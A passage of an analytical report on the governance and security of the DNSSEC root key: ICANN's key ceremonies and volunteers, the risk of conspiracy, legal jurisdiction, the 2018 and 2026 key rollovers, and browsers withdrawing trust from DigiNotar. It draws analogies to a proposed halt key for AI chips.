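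The rest of the protection comes from the other roles. If the site has one administrator and one witness, each is dishonest with probability 0.05. Each safe has two controllers, and one of them is enough to open it, so the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Multiplying everything gives

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000009,

or about 9 in 100 million, comfortably below ICANN's limit.

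However, IANA's 2022 procedure requires at least two administrators and two witnesses for each site, and preferably four of each. A conspiracy can therefore use whichever administrator and witness happen to be dishonest.

| Administrators and witnesses in the pool | Chance of enough dishonest people at one site |
|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.09 in a million |
| 2 of each | 0.34 in a million |
| 4 of each | 1.2 in a million |

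The figure is slightly above the limit with the preferred number of staff. If the two sites share those eight people, as IANA allows, the chance that either site has a full set of conspirators is about 2.5 in a million. A larger pool makes ceremonies easier to staff but also gives a conspirator more people to recruit from.

The backup is much safer by the same method. The chance that at least five of the seven share holders are dishonest is about 6 in a million. A thief would also need an administrator, a witness and a controller of the equipment safe. That lowers the chance to about 1.5 in a billion if there is one administrator and one witness, or 20 in a billion if there are four of each.

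These numbers are weak forecasts because they depend heavily on the assumed 5 percent. Raising it to 10 percent increases the first figure about a hundredfold, to 9 in a million. The method is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every case in which there are enough dishonest people, even if they never find each other or agree on a plan.

The bigger problem is that multiplying the probabilities assumes one person's dishonesty doesn't make anyone else's more likely. A bribe, a threat or a court order may reach several people at once, particularly if they work for the same organization. Suppose the administrator, the witness and both safe controllers follow one improper instruction from above. The only protection left in the calculation is then the officers, at 1 in 266, and even that figure assumes nobody forces open the boxes. The most likely adversary for a halt key is a government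 with power over a whole institution, so a calculation that treats individuals as independent would be misleading.

ICANN's figure also covers only the risk of misuse. If each person independently had a 5 percent chance of being unavailable on a given day, the chance that five or more officers would be unavailable would be the same 6 in a million. But both controllers of a given safe would be unavailable one day in 400, and with two safes, this would happen to at least one of them about one day in 200. By this reckoning, a shortage of people is thousands of times more likely to disrupt a ceremony than a conspiracy is to corrupt one. ICANN can tolerate this because it signs a quarter ahead and can try again the next day or at the other site, but the signers of an urgent halt order might not be able to wait a day.

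### Choosing the representatives

How independent the officers and share holders are of one another depends on whom ICANN chooses. It selects them from outside volunteers who submit a statement of interest. Applicants use a form published by IANA to give their citizenship, place of residence, employer, education, career, two to four references and the role they would prefer. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) reports that the selection has several stages and that the criteria include security awareness, operational experience and familiarity with DNSSEC.

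According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, ICANN aims to improve confidence in DNSSEC among the wider internet community. It looks for recognized members of the DNS technical community, which is sensible because the job consists largely of noticing when a technical procedure goes wrong. However, they belong to a fairly small profession, and may know one another and share assumptions about how the internet should work. A halt key's custodians might need other qualifications, such as knowledge of AI or the confidence of rival governments.

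ICANN announced eight new representatives on November 18, 2025, according to NicNames. Lodrina Cherne, from the United States, took over a crypto officer's post in Culpeper. The other seven joined a reserve list, now with 12 names, from which ICANN can fill vacancies. They are Alison Wood, Ryan Hurst and Tim April from the United States, Nabil Benamar from Morocco, Kenny Huang from Taiwan, Matt Pounsett from Canada and Nathalie Trenaman from the Netherlands.

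When an officer leaves, the outgoing and incoming officers normally attend a ceremony together and check the contents of the box. The new officer receives two keys to a new lock and tries both. Two officers in El Segundo were replaced this way in February 2025. One of them was Carlos Martinez Cagnazzo, who had held the post since 2010. Martinez Cagnazzo (2025) describes the ceremony as almost ritualistic in his farewell, *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*.

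ICANN calls the term limited, but the practice statement doesn't specify a maximum, and four of the 21 people now serving have been there for fifteen years, since 2010. Three of those four are recovery key share holders. Turnover has since increased, with 14 of the 21 starting in 2022 or later. Long service brings experience, but it also gives an outsider more time to find and influence a holder, especially because IANA publishes the names.

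The 21 officers and share holders come from 17 countries, according to IANA's list. The officers for Culpeper are from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Those for El Segundo are from Tanzania, Germany, the Philippines, Sweden, Iceland, Brazil and Mauritius. No two officers at the same site are from the same country, so any three who activate an HSM come from three countries. The share holders are from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States, which has two. No country therefore has enough share holders to rebuild the master key, or the three needed to block a recovery.

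Having volunteers in different countries makes it harder for one government to pressure enough of them at home, though every signing still takes place in the United States.

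## What the root's keyholders can and cannot decide

Many news stories claim that a handful of people hold the keys to the internet. Business Insider's *The internet is still actually controlled by 14 people* counts seven key holders and seven backups, and gives the example of someone sending people to fake bank websites. ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023), a reply to such stories, says that about fifty people are directly involved in the ceremonies, including the 21 outside volunteers, and that each ceremony needs at least a dozen people. IANA's procedure lists nine, so the higher figure may include people elsewhere who grant access to the building.

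The popular claim mainly overstates what the root key can do. A thief who stole the key and wanted to send a bank's customers to a fake site could sign a false key set containing a key of their own, use that key to sign a false root zone, and continue down the tree to a false address for the bank. However, the root servers would still publish the real zone, so the thief would also have to insert the forged records into the victims' DNS traffic. The fake site would usually need a false certificate as well. The volunteers have much less power than this thief because they never get a copy of the key.

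### Refusing and reporting

The crypto officers' main power is to stay away from key ceremonies. ICANNWiki's *Trusted Community Representative* notes that ICANN can't use the root key in normal operations without them, and IANA's *Travel Support for Trusted Community Representatives* warns that a single late cancellation may force ICANN to reschedule or cancel a ceremony. To stop all signing, ten of the fourteen officers would have to stay away, five from each site, because either site can sign without the other.

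The officers couldn't use this power to veto a particular decision, because ceremonies don't deal with the contents of the root zone. If they objected to removing a country's domain, they could only block the next quarter's key sets. Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures. Once those ran out, resolvers that check signatures would reject answers for every top-level domain, including the one the officers wanted to protect.

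ICANN could also replace officers who refused to cooperate. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, it may dismiss an officer who doesn't attend at least one ceremony a year. It may also retire officers who have served more than five years, though normally no more than one per ceremony. ICANN chooses the replacements. The criteria call for geographic diversity but don't reserve a place for any country, and five of the 12 people on the current reserve list are from the United States.

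The volunteers can also speak up. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks crypto officers to give feedback during the ceremony and to attest to the internet community afterwards that ICANN conducted it properly. An officer who saw something wrong could object on the spot, decline to attest and tell other engineers why. This would embarrass ICANN, which says it uses volunteers to build confidence in DNSSEC, but it wouldn't undo a signature. The officers are unpaid, although ICANN offers them flights, hotels and $300 per ceremony for incidental expenses.

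### Who makes the decisions

An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) formally operates the root key under a contract with ICANN. PTI uses ICANN's buildings and staff, so the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The volunteers have a formal part in only a few of the decisions that PTI, ICANN and Verisign make about the root.

| Decision | Who makes it | Volunteers' formal part |
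|---|---|---|
| Accepting a change to a top-level domain's entry | PTI | None |
| Signing and publishing the root zone | Verisign | None |
| Signing a quarter's key sets | PTI, at a ceremony | At least three crypto officers must take part |
| Changing the rules for the root key | A committee of PTI and ICANN staff | They may comment, as anyone may |
| Choosing and dismissing volunteers | ICANN | None |
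| Departing from normal procedures in a disaster | PTI's management | None in approving it |
| Choosing a new operator for the root key | ICANN | None |

Changes to the root zone start with the operator of a top-level domain. If the operator of .org moves to new servers, for instance, it sends a request to PTI, which checks it. Verisign then makes the change, generates a new root zone file and sends it to the 12 organizations that run the root servers. According to ICANN's practice statement, these organizations have no part in making policy or modifying data. Verisign (2024) describes how it signs and distributes the zone in its own practice statement. This process can take place without a ceremony or any volunteers.

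A committee called the Policy Management Authority sets the rules for the root key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority Charter* (2025) lists the voting members as the chair, the head of PTI and the heads of six ICANN departments, including legal. A decision needs 75 percent of the votes, or six of eight. A single vote against forces more discussion but isn't a veto. The volunteers, governments and other outsiders have no seats, though anyone may write to the committee's mailing list.

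This committee oversees the practice statement and each year reviews the 16 supporting documents that IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists, on subjects from passwords to replacing a stolen key. It invites suggestions from the public and gives notice of material changes, but it alone decides which changes are material. Urgent security changes take effect as soon as it publishes them. The charter forbids the committee to discuss legal matters, which are left to ICANN's legal department. ICANN's lawyers would therefore handle any court order about the root key, and neither the committee nor the volunteers would have a formal say.

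In a disaster, PTI may depart from its normal controls if its management consents. The practice statement limits such departures to those necessary for the signing and requires PTI to document and communicate them. In some emergencies, PTI may also sign further ahead than the usual 180 days and store the extra signatures, if Verisign agrees and both organizations' executives approve. These rules are reasonable for keeping the DNS running, but they let the people whom the controls are supposed to restrain approve exceptions.

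ICANN would also choose a successor if PTI could no longer do the job. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025), the successor would create its own root key and bring its equipment to a ceremony, where PTI would add the new key to the root's key set. PTI would destroy the old private key after ICANN confirmed that the successor's systems worked.

### What changed in October 2016

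Before October 2016, the US government also had a formal role in changes to the root zone. *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (Henderson, 2016), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how this worked for country-code domains such as Iran's .ir. ICANN recommended who should run a domain, the US Commerce Department authorized the change, and Verisign carried it out under a contract with the department. In a brief for the same case, the government called its role "largely symbolic" and said it checked only that ICANN had followed its process and avoided technical errors. It also said the DNS should be "free from the control of any government, including our own".

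Pressure for such a change began before ICANN's founding in 1998. Internet Governance Project's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (2022) lists early reasons for moving control of the DNS away from the US government, including that a growing share of internet users lived outside the United States and wanted a part in running it. The government announced in 2014 that it planned to give up its remaining oversight. Once it did, changes to the root zone no longer needed the Commerce Department's authorization. Verisign now maintains the zone under a contract with ICANN.

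The transition removed a government department from the routine but didn't move the organizations or the key. ICANN is a California nonprofit, PTI's address is in Los Angeles, and Verisign is an American company. The root key is kept in California and Virginia, and California law governs the practice statement. American courts and lawmakers therefore still have the same power over ICANN as over other organizations in the country.

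The United States also controls who can get to the ceremonies. IANA tells volunteers to keep a US visa if they need one, because an emergency ceremony could take place 48 to 72 hours after it is announced. Only one of the fourteen crypto officers is listed under the United States. If the government kept the other thirteen out, neither site would have the three officers it needs. ICANN could then appoint people from the reserve list who are already in the country, or its affiliate's management could approve an exception to the rules. The officers' home governments would have no formal say in either case.

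The practice statement also allows PTI to disclose confidential information if it believes in good faith that a subpoena or similar demand requires it. The statement lists private keys as confidential information, so the clause, read literally, would let PTI hand over the root key, although that may not have been the intent. An American court would have trouble compelling enough recovery key share holders to decrypt the backup, because most of the holders are listed under other countries. This is probably the best protection that the volunteers' geography provides, but it doesn't protect the working HSMs, because the smart cards that activate them are in the same buildings.

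### Creditors try to seize country domains

In Weinstein v. Iran, an American court dealt with a demand on ICANN. The plaintiffs were victims of terrorist attacks and their relatives, who had won seven judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea, worth about $1.8 billion in total, but had trouble collecting. In June 2014 they served ICANN with writs of attachment, which are used to seize a debtor's property held by someone else. They wanted the domains .ir, .sy and .kp and the supporting internet addresses.

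ICANN replied that the domains weren't property, didn't belong to the three governments and weren't in the United States. It also said that it couldn't transfer them on its own and that the court had no jurisdiction. The district court sided with ICANN in November 2014. It reasoned that District of Columbia law didn't allow anyone to seize a country's domain, because the domain can't be separated from the services that make it work.

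The appeals court upheld this result on August 2, 2016, but for a different reason. Judge Henderson, writing for a unanimous panel, rejected ICANN's argument that foreign states' immunity left the court without jurisdiction. She assumed, without deciding, that local law didn't prevent the seizure. Justia's *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) notes that the plaintiffs holding three of the judgments had forfeited their claims. The plaintiffs holding the other four could still rely on an exception that removes immunity from the property of a state that has sponsored terrorism.

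Even so, the plaintiffs lost. According to Law.co, the court assumed that the domains were property they could otherwise attach, but held that a seizure would harm ICANN and other third parties who weren't liable for the attacks. The law on foreign states' immunity allows courts to protect such parties. Corwin, in *Court of Appeals Avoids “Doomsday Effect” in Iran ccTLD Decision*, wrote that the court had used this authority to avoid a possible "doomsday effect".

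The ruling protected ICANN, but ICANN is still subject to American courts. The judges weighed the harm to outsiders and left open whether country domains can be property and whether a court may order ICANN to transfer one. Another court might weigh that harm differently if, for example, the request came from the US government on national security grounds instead of from private creditors.

The root key played no part in the dispute. The plaintiffs wanted control of entries in the root zone, and if they had won, the change would have gone through ICANN, the Commerce Department and Verisign. The case therefore leaves open whether a court could order ICANN to use the root key or to stop using it.

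### Ukraine asks for Russia's removal

On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, ICANN received a letter from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reprints his appeal for "strict sanctions" against Russia in the field of DNS regulation. Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space* includes his first two requests, that ICANN revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily, and help revoke the certificates of websites that used them. Engadget's *ICANN says it won't kick Russia off the internet* reports the third, that ICANN shut down root servers in Moscow and St. Petersburg.

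ICANN's chief executive refused Ukraine's request on March 2 (Marby, 2022). He wrote that ICANN acts to keep the internet's workings from being politicized and has "no sanction-levying authority". Its mission doesn't include punishing anyone or restricting access to parts of the internet. He also argued that ICANN couldn't carry out the request, because the internet is decentralized and "no one actor has the ability to control it or shut it down".

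Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* suggests that Ukraine may have misunderstood the extent of ICANN's powers. This is fair for two of the requests, since certificate authorities issue website certificates and several independent organizations run the root servers. It is less fair for the request to remove domains, because PTI could have approved the removal of .ru and Verisign could have published a root zone without it. Most people then couldn't have reached .ru sites because, as Henderson explains, a top-level domain that isn't in the root is effectively invisible to ordinary users. ICANN therefore refused to remove the domains more because of how it viewed its mission than because of any technical limit.

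None of Ukraine's requests required the root key either. Verisign would have used its zone signing key to sign a root zone without .ru, as it does for any other root zone, and the volunteer crypto officers could neither have carried out the removal nor prevented it. They had no formal part in the decision, and ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, answered Ukraine within two days. He could reasonably say that ICANN exists to keep the internet working, but a body set up to stop AI chips could not give that answer.

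### Witnesses and jurisdiction

The best argument for ICANN's arrangement is that outside witnesses make it hard to misuse the root key in secret. Someone who tried it during a ceremony would have to deceive several people from different countries who know the procedure and don't work for ICANN. Between ceremonies, they would have to get past the armed guards and sensors that ICANN describes, and then hide the broken seals. It also helps that the volunteers have no power to remove domains, because a government that wanted a rival's domain removed would gain little by bribing or threatening them.

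Critics can reply that a government with a court order doesn't need secrecy. One legal system has jurisdiction over both facilities, every HSM and the three organizations that run the root. Witnesses might expose an order to misuse the key, but they couldn't overturn it. An order to remove a country's domain wouldn't involve the witnesses, because it could go straight to Verisign. People around the world would notice the missing domain almost immediately, and would then have to decide whether to keep using a root that one government had altered.

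Both arguments are sound because they concern different threats. The volunteers protect well against a dishonest employee or a covert operation, but much less well against a government that acts openly through its own courts. The two cases are somewhat reassuring about the second threat, since ICANN refused a sympathetic government and an American court refused sympathetic creditors. But in both cases the protection depended on the judgment of an American institution, and people elsewhere had no vote.

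Moving one of the two facilities abroad would address only part of the critics' complaint. The termination plan doesn't require a successor's facilities to be in the United States, so a future operator could perhaps build one in another country. If the American government then blocked ceremonies in the United States, the operator could still sign abroad. But each site has everything needed to produce a signature, so a second government could seize a working copy of the key.

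## When the root key could not be used, and how it is replaced

If both of ICANN's facilities closed, the DNS would keep working for weeks because Verisign would still have signed key sets to publish. A missed ceremony or even a lost key therefore does no immediate harm. ICANN relied on these key sets twice in 2020, when a safe would not open and when the pandemic kept its crypto officers at home. It has also replaced the root key twice, which takes much longer because resolvers worldwide have to accept the new one.

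### A reserve of signatures

If ICANN missed its deadline for signing a quarter's key sets, Verisign's remaining signatures would last for the 33 days until that quarter began, and about ten days into it because each signature stays valid after its slot ends.

Signing ahead makes the system less secure because nobody can recall a signature. If someone stole Verisign's zone signing key, they could use any key set containing it that ICANN had already signed, until the signature on that set expired. This is a good reason for ICANN's usual 180-day limit.

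ICANN's practice statement includes a timetable for replacing a lost root key. ICANN would discover the loss no later than the ceremony where it next tried to use the key. It would create a new key there or at another ceremony within 48 hours. If it couldn't arrange a ceremony in time, it would have to create an interim key and publish it as a trust anchor by the same deadline. Resolver operators would then get at least 30 days' notice before the new key began signing. The 48 hours and the 30 days take up 32 of the 33 days available, which leaves one day for further problems.

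Operators would also have more work than in a planned replacement. Normally ICANN uses the old key to sign a key set that contains the new key, and many resolvers accept the new key on that basis. ICANN can't do this once the old key is lost. Unless resolvers already trusted a spare key, their operators would have to install the new one by hand or through a software update, and a resolver without it would stop working. The timetable also calls for ICANN to mark the lost key as revoked, but resolvers act on a revocation only if the revoked key has signed it. The practice statement doesn't explain how ICANN would get that signature.

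A stolen key is more urgent, because the thief can use it at once. ICANN's security staff would draw up a plan, which the Policy Management Authority and PTI's executives would have to approve. ICANN must be able to publish an interim trust anchor within 48 hours in this case too. It would still have its own copy of the stolen key and might use it to introduce the replacement to resolvers automatically. However, resolvers would have no valid trust anchor if ICANN revoked the stolen key before they trusted the new one. They might therefore accept signatures from both ICANN and the thief for several weeks.

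If a disaster destroys one facility, ICANN plans to restore essential operations within 48 hours and recover fully at the other site within a week.

### The safe and the pandemic

ICANN had planned a ceremony in El Segundo for February 12, 2020. The day before, staff found that they couldn't open one of the two safes because its lock had failed. A locksmith drilled into the safe, and ICANN held the ceremony within days.

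The ceremony was to produce signatures for the quarter starting on April 1, seven weeks later. Under the 33-day rule, ICANN had until February 28, which gave it 16 days to fix the safe or arrange a ceremony in Culpeper. The delay used only part of that time, and resolvers were unaffected.

The safe's lock had broken, though nobody had attacked it or refused to cooperate. ICANN's probability calculation covers dishonest people, and its thresholds allow for absent ones, but neither accounts for a broken lock. Any lock that protects a key from thieves can also fail and keep out the key's rightful users. ICANN was fortunate that the signatures could wait while someone drilled the safe open.

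The next ceremony was due that April, when pandemic travel restrictions kept the crypto officers away. ICANN stores the officers' smart cards in deposit boxes, so staff needed only the keys to the boxes. Several officers sent their keys to ICANN in tamper-evident packaging. Staff opened the boxes in El Segundo on April 23 and used the cards while officers watched by video.

ICANN signed key sets for three quarters instead of one, covering July 2020 to March 2021, so that it wouldn't have to hold another ceremony until early 2021. The last signatures had to stay valid until April 2021, almost a year after they were made and about twice the usual limit. Under the current practice statement, ICANN may give Verisign a set of such extra signatures only when all of them will expire within 180 days.

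The April ceremony relaxed several safeguards:

- Officers gave up physical possession of their keys.
- No officer was in the room to examine the bags and cards or to stop the proceedings in person.
- ICANN created signatures for dates much further ahead than its rules normally allow.

The HSM still required three cards, but it worked whether an officer or an employee inserted them. Each officer had consented by sending a key and could have refused. Once enough keys had arrived, though, ICANN's staff had everything they needed to sign. The officers could notice irregularities over the video link but could not prevent them.

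This was a sensible compromise, and ICANN made it openly. But the outside volunteers are there partly in case ICANN's staff misbehave, and an emergency that ICANN had not caused left the staff holding the volunteers' keys.

The pandemic also delayed the replacement of the root key. In *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, a talk to network operators, ICANN researcher Roy Arends (2026) explains that ICANN had meant to prepare a new key in 2020 and start using it in 2021, but its volunteers couldn't travel in either year. ICANN kept signing with the existing key, and in-person ceremonies didn't resume until 2022.

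### How resolvers come to trust a new key

Engineers call the replacement of a key a rollover. In *Rolling the Root Key* (2026), Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia Pacific internet address registry APNIC, gives two reasons for regular rollovers. The longer a key is in use, the more time an attacker has to break it, and the people who run the system need practice at changing keys.

No higher level of the DNS can vouch for a new root key, so the old one has to. The latest rollover went through these steps, with dates from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* except where noted:

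1. ICANN generated the new key, KSK-2024, on April 26, 2024, and later copied it to its other facility. According to Huston, IANA posted the public half on its website that July.
2. On January 11, 2025, Verisign began publishing a root key set that contained both keys and carried the old key's signature.
3. From February 10, 2025, resolvers that update automatically could trust the new key, because they had been receiving it for 30 days.
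4. On October 11, 2026, the new key took over the signing. The old key, KSK-2017, stayed in the published set but no longer signed it.
5. On January 11, 2027, ICANN is due to mark the old key as revoked. Both keys sign this change, and resolvers that update automatically then stop trusting the old one.
6. On March 22, 2027, the old key is due to leave the key set. ICANN will destroy the private half at its next ceremony.

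The dates January 11 and October 11 come from dividing each quarter into ten-day slots, because the second slot begins on the eleventh day. ICANN can postpone or reverse any step before the old key is revoked, since resolvers still trust that key until then.

The 30-day wait is part of RFC 5011, the IETF standard for automatic updates. A resolver starts a timer when it first receives a new key in a set signed by the old key. If it then receives a valid set without the new key, it stops the timer and must start again. It adds the new key to its trust anchors only after 30 days have passed and it has received at least two valid sets containing the key.

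A resolver waits a month before it trusts a new key. A thief with the old key would have to keep genuine key sets away from the resolver for that month to add a key of their own, which gives ICANN time to notice and revoke the stolen key. Without the wait, the thief could add the key in one step. The wait also prevents ICANN from replacing the root key quickly, even in an emergency.

A chip with Petrie's hardwired public key couldn't take part in a rollover. If a chip did accept new keys through a rollover, whoever held the old key would choose the new one.

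Some resolvers don't follow RFC 5011. Arends notes that three common programs (BIND, Unbound and Knot Resolver) use it by default, while PowerDNS Recursor gets the new key only when its operator updates the software or the settings. Automatic updates under RFC 5011 can also fail. A resolver needs permission to write the new key to disk, and Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* (2026) warns that a resolver may lose its saved keys when moved to another machine. The subtitle of Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) raises the newer concern that AI-written code may contain its own DNS configuration.

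### The postponed rollover of 2018

ICANN planned the first rollover for October 11, 2017. In the months before, root server operators began receiving a new kind of message in which resolvers list the root keys they trust. Wessels of Verisign and Arends of ICANN (2026) recall that relatively few resolvers sent these messages and that many of the reports made little sense. Some resolvers listed keys that had never been in use at the root. Others appeared to have the new key at one time and only the old one at another, which could happen when several resolvers shared an internet address.

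ICANN postponed the rollover for a year. It used the time to study the messages and to contact resolver operators who apparently weren't ready and software developers who hadn't added the new key to their programs. Its board approved the new date in September 2018, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). The old key still worked and nobody suspected a theft, so waiting did little harm. If someone had stolen the key, ICANN would have had to act on the same confusing data.

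The new key took over at 16:00 UTC on October 11, 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no sign that a significant number of users had suffered lasting problems. ICANN and its community had agreed beforehand on how much harm would justify returning to the old key, and ICANN found that the problems were far below that level.

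In *Root Zone KSK Rollover update*, Arends counted fewer than ten reports of trouble on Twitter, mailing lists and operators' forums, mostly about minor issues. He also listed two outages that the rollover might have caused, at the Irish internet provider eir and at Consolidated Communications in Vermont. ICANN was still seeking information from both companies. Wessels and Arends now attribute the few disruptions to poor preparation and misconfigured systems, and see no evidence that the update mechanism failed.

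### The key that ICANN never used

Once ceremonies were back to normal, ICANN generated another root key, KSK-2023, on April 27, 2023. ICANN never used it to sign a root key set, because the manufacturer no longer supported the HSMs that held it, and the key would have had to stay in service without that support. ICANN bought HSMs from a different company and generated KSK-2024 in them almost exactly a year after KSK-2023.

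Moving a key between different makers' HSMs can be difficult, because the devices are built not to release it. ICANN could abandon KSK-2023 because resolvers hadn't yet started to trust it. The problem would have been much worse if it had arisen after the key was published. A key that many devices depend on may have to outlast the hardware that holds it, so its custodians need a plan for moving or replacing it before the supplier stops supporting the hardware.

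Because of these delays, KSK-2017 signed for exactly eight years, from October 2018 to October 2026. The first root key also served for about eight years. The practice statement calls for a rollover as required or after five years.

### Two ways to measure readiness

A resolver that lacked the new key on October 11, 2026 would start rejecting signed answers, so ICANN needed to know how many resolvers still lacked it. Because ICANN can't inspect other people's resolvers, researchers rely on two signals, which gave very different results in the spring of 2026.

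The root servers receive one of the signals, the same kind of message that had confused ICANN in 2017. A resolver puts the identifying numbers of its trusted keys into a query, for example by looking up the name "_ta-4f66-9728", where the two codes stand for KSK-2017 and KSK-2024. The share of reporting resolvers with the new key rose sharply in February 2025, 30 days after the key was published, as expected under RFC 5011. Wessels and Arends put the share above 95 percent after about 500 days, almost the same as at that point before the 2018 rollover.

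The 95 percent figure counts resolvers rather than users, so a resolver that serves millions of customers counts the same as one on a laptop. Resolvers that don't send the signal are not counted, and when one resolver passes queries through another, the root server's data may not show which of them reported the keys. The figure therefore shows that automatic updating worked in most of the resolvers that report, but it is little guide to how many users were at risk.

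APNIC measured users with the second signal, called the sentinel. APNIC places online advertisements that make people's browsers look up specially constructed names. For one kind of name, a resolver that supports the sentinel answers normally if it trusts a given key and returns an error if it doesn't. For another kind, the responses are reversed. APNIC can then check whether the browser tried to fetch an image from each address.

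| Resolver's state | "Is this key trusted?" | "Is this key not trusted?" |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the new key | Image request arrives | Error, no image request |
| Lacks the new key | Error, no image request | Image request arrives |
| Doesn't support the sentinel | Image request arrives | Image request arrives |

In April 2026, more than a year after most resolvers should have accepted the new key, Huston found that only about 17 percent of users behind validating resolvers (which check DNSSEC signatures) appeared to have one that trusted it. These were slightly less than half of the users whose resolvers seemed to support the sentinel. On April 20, APNIC checked the results by adding the opposite question, whether a resolver did not trust the new key. The share of users whose resolvers clearly trusted the key fell to 12 percent, and 7 percent had resolvers that clearly didn't. For the remaining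 81 percent, the results were unclear.

Huston thought the low figures improbable, and the test's design gives good reason to doubt them. When a resolver returns this kind of error, the user's computer usually tries another resolver. If the second one doesn't support the sentinel, it answers normally and the error disappears. People may also close a page before the browser has fetched all the images, which APNIC can't distinguish from an error. The extra question seems to have made this worse, because the share of users with a clear result for the old key also fell, although nothing about that key had changed.

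Both methods work worst for the resolvers ICANN most needed to know about. A neglected resolver running old software is less likely to have the new key and also less likely to support a recent reporting method. Huston's answer to whether resolvers had learned the new key was "We just don't know." He did not expect better data by October and thought everyone would have to trust that resolver software followed the standards.

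### October 11, 2026

ICANN went ahead this time. The new key had been in the root zone for 21 months; RFC 5011 requires 30 days. In August 2026, ICANN published guidance in seven languages on what operators should check and how users might notice a failure (ICANN, 2026). It told operators who had configured their trust anchors by hand to confirm that their systems were ready.

The new key took over at 14:00 UTC on a Sunday, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Failures wouldn't all have appeared at once, because resolvers may keep a copy of the root key set for up to 48 hours. An unprepared resolver could have worked normally until Tuesday.

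According to JPRS's summary of ICANN's October 15 report, ICANN announced that the rollover had finished as planned, but it had received reports that the change had affected some systems. It was still assessing these reports and would continue to monitor the situation. The summary does not give the number of affected systems or users. By October 15 the 48 hours had passed, so most unprepared resolvers would already have failed, and a very large outage would probably have been obvious.

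APNIC's much more alarming estimate was that 60 million people, about 1 percent of the world's internet users, were behind resolvers that reported not trusting the new key. If all those reports had been accurate and those people had no other resolver to fall back on, they would have lost access to most of the internet. ICANN's account describes nothing on that scale. The sentinel's known errors could explain much of the gap, and some of those people may have had a second resolver that was ready or didn't check signatures. The estimate is better understood as a count of people whose resolvers gave a worrying signal than of people who went offline.

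A Bulgarian operator stopped validating DNSSEC signatures. A resolver that doesn't check signatures doesn't need the new key, so its users can reach websites again, but they lose DNSSEC's protection against forged answers. The operator didn't need ICANN's permission, because each operator chooses whether to validate. Huston estimates that only about 35 percent of internet users use resolvers that validate. Turning off validation is a convenient fix for a resolver after a failed rollover, but the owner of an AI chip must not be able to turn off the chip's check, or the halt key would be useless.

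Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5 percent of reporting resolvers still trusted the original root key, which ICANN revoked in January 2019. Huston suspects that some operating systems still include the old key in their software updates. A thief with that private key could still deceive those resolvers, so it matters that ICANN destroys a private key after it leaves the key set.

ICANN plans a rollover every three years, starting in 2029. Arends says the next one may also change the type of cryptography, which would require Verisign to replace its zone signing key at the same time. Under IANA's plan, each new key will spend about two years in the root zone as a standby before it takes over. If ICANN lost the active key during those years, it could switch to the standby key, which most resolvers would already trust, instead of giving operators 30 days to install a new one.

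There won't always be a standby key, because ICANN will generate each successor only after the previous rollover. Until January 2027, ICANN can return to KSK-2017. After it revokes that key, resolvers will have no spare until they accept the next one, which is planned for late 2027.

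## How browsers withdrew trust from DigiNotar and Symantec

DNSSEC has a single root key, so a resolver operator who loses confidence in ICANN can do little except stop checking signatures. Browsers accept many CAs and can drop one while the rest keep working. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyber-attack in Europe highlights Internet risks* (2011) put the number of CAs besides DigiNotar at 500. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days but took well over a year to drop Symantec, which had issued almost a third of the web's certificates.

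### Revocation and distrust

Revocation is a CA's cancellation of a certificate it issued. A CA might revoke a certificate because it issued it by mistake or because someone stole the website's private key. The CA can publish a list of revoked serial numbers or run a server that answers queries under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser sends the server a certificate's serial number, and the server replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown" (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*).

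Both methods work only if the CA knows which certificates are bad and is willing to cancel them. Even then, an attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the OCSP query, and browsers have usually accepted a certificate when no reply arrived.

When the maker of a browser or operating system distrusts a CA, its software rejects every certificate from that CA, including those of legitimate websites. The maker therefore doesn't need a list of the bad certificates.

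Browser makers withdraw trust from a certificate authority (CA) through a software update. A website's certificate usually leads to a root certificate through one or more intermediate certificates, each signed with the key of the one above. The browser accepts the site only if this chain ends at a root in its store. Deleting a root breaks every chain that ends there, but some of the CA's certificates may still work if another CA has also signed one of its intermediates (cross-signing). Mozilla (2011), which makes Firefox, had to close this gap after it deleted DigiNotar's root. Its next update marked the root and several intermediates as explicitly distrusted, so Firefox would reject them even if another CA had signed them.

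Firefox normally lets users click past a warning about an unknown CA, but it can remove that option for a CA explicitly marked as distrusted.

Updates reach some devices sooner than others. *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) reports that Windows Vista and later versions were safe once Microsoft removed DigiNotar's two roots from its central list, but Windows XP needed a separate update. A device that never receives updates keeps trusting the CA.

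### DigiNotar keeps a break-in to itself

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture with Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in at DigiNotar, first for DigiNotar itself and then for the Dutch interior ministry. The dates below come from Fox-IT's final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), and from Prins' interim report.

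| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17 | An intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
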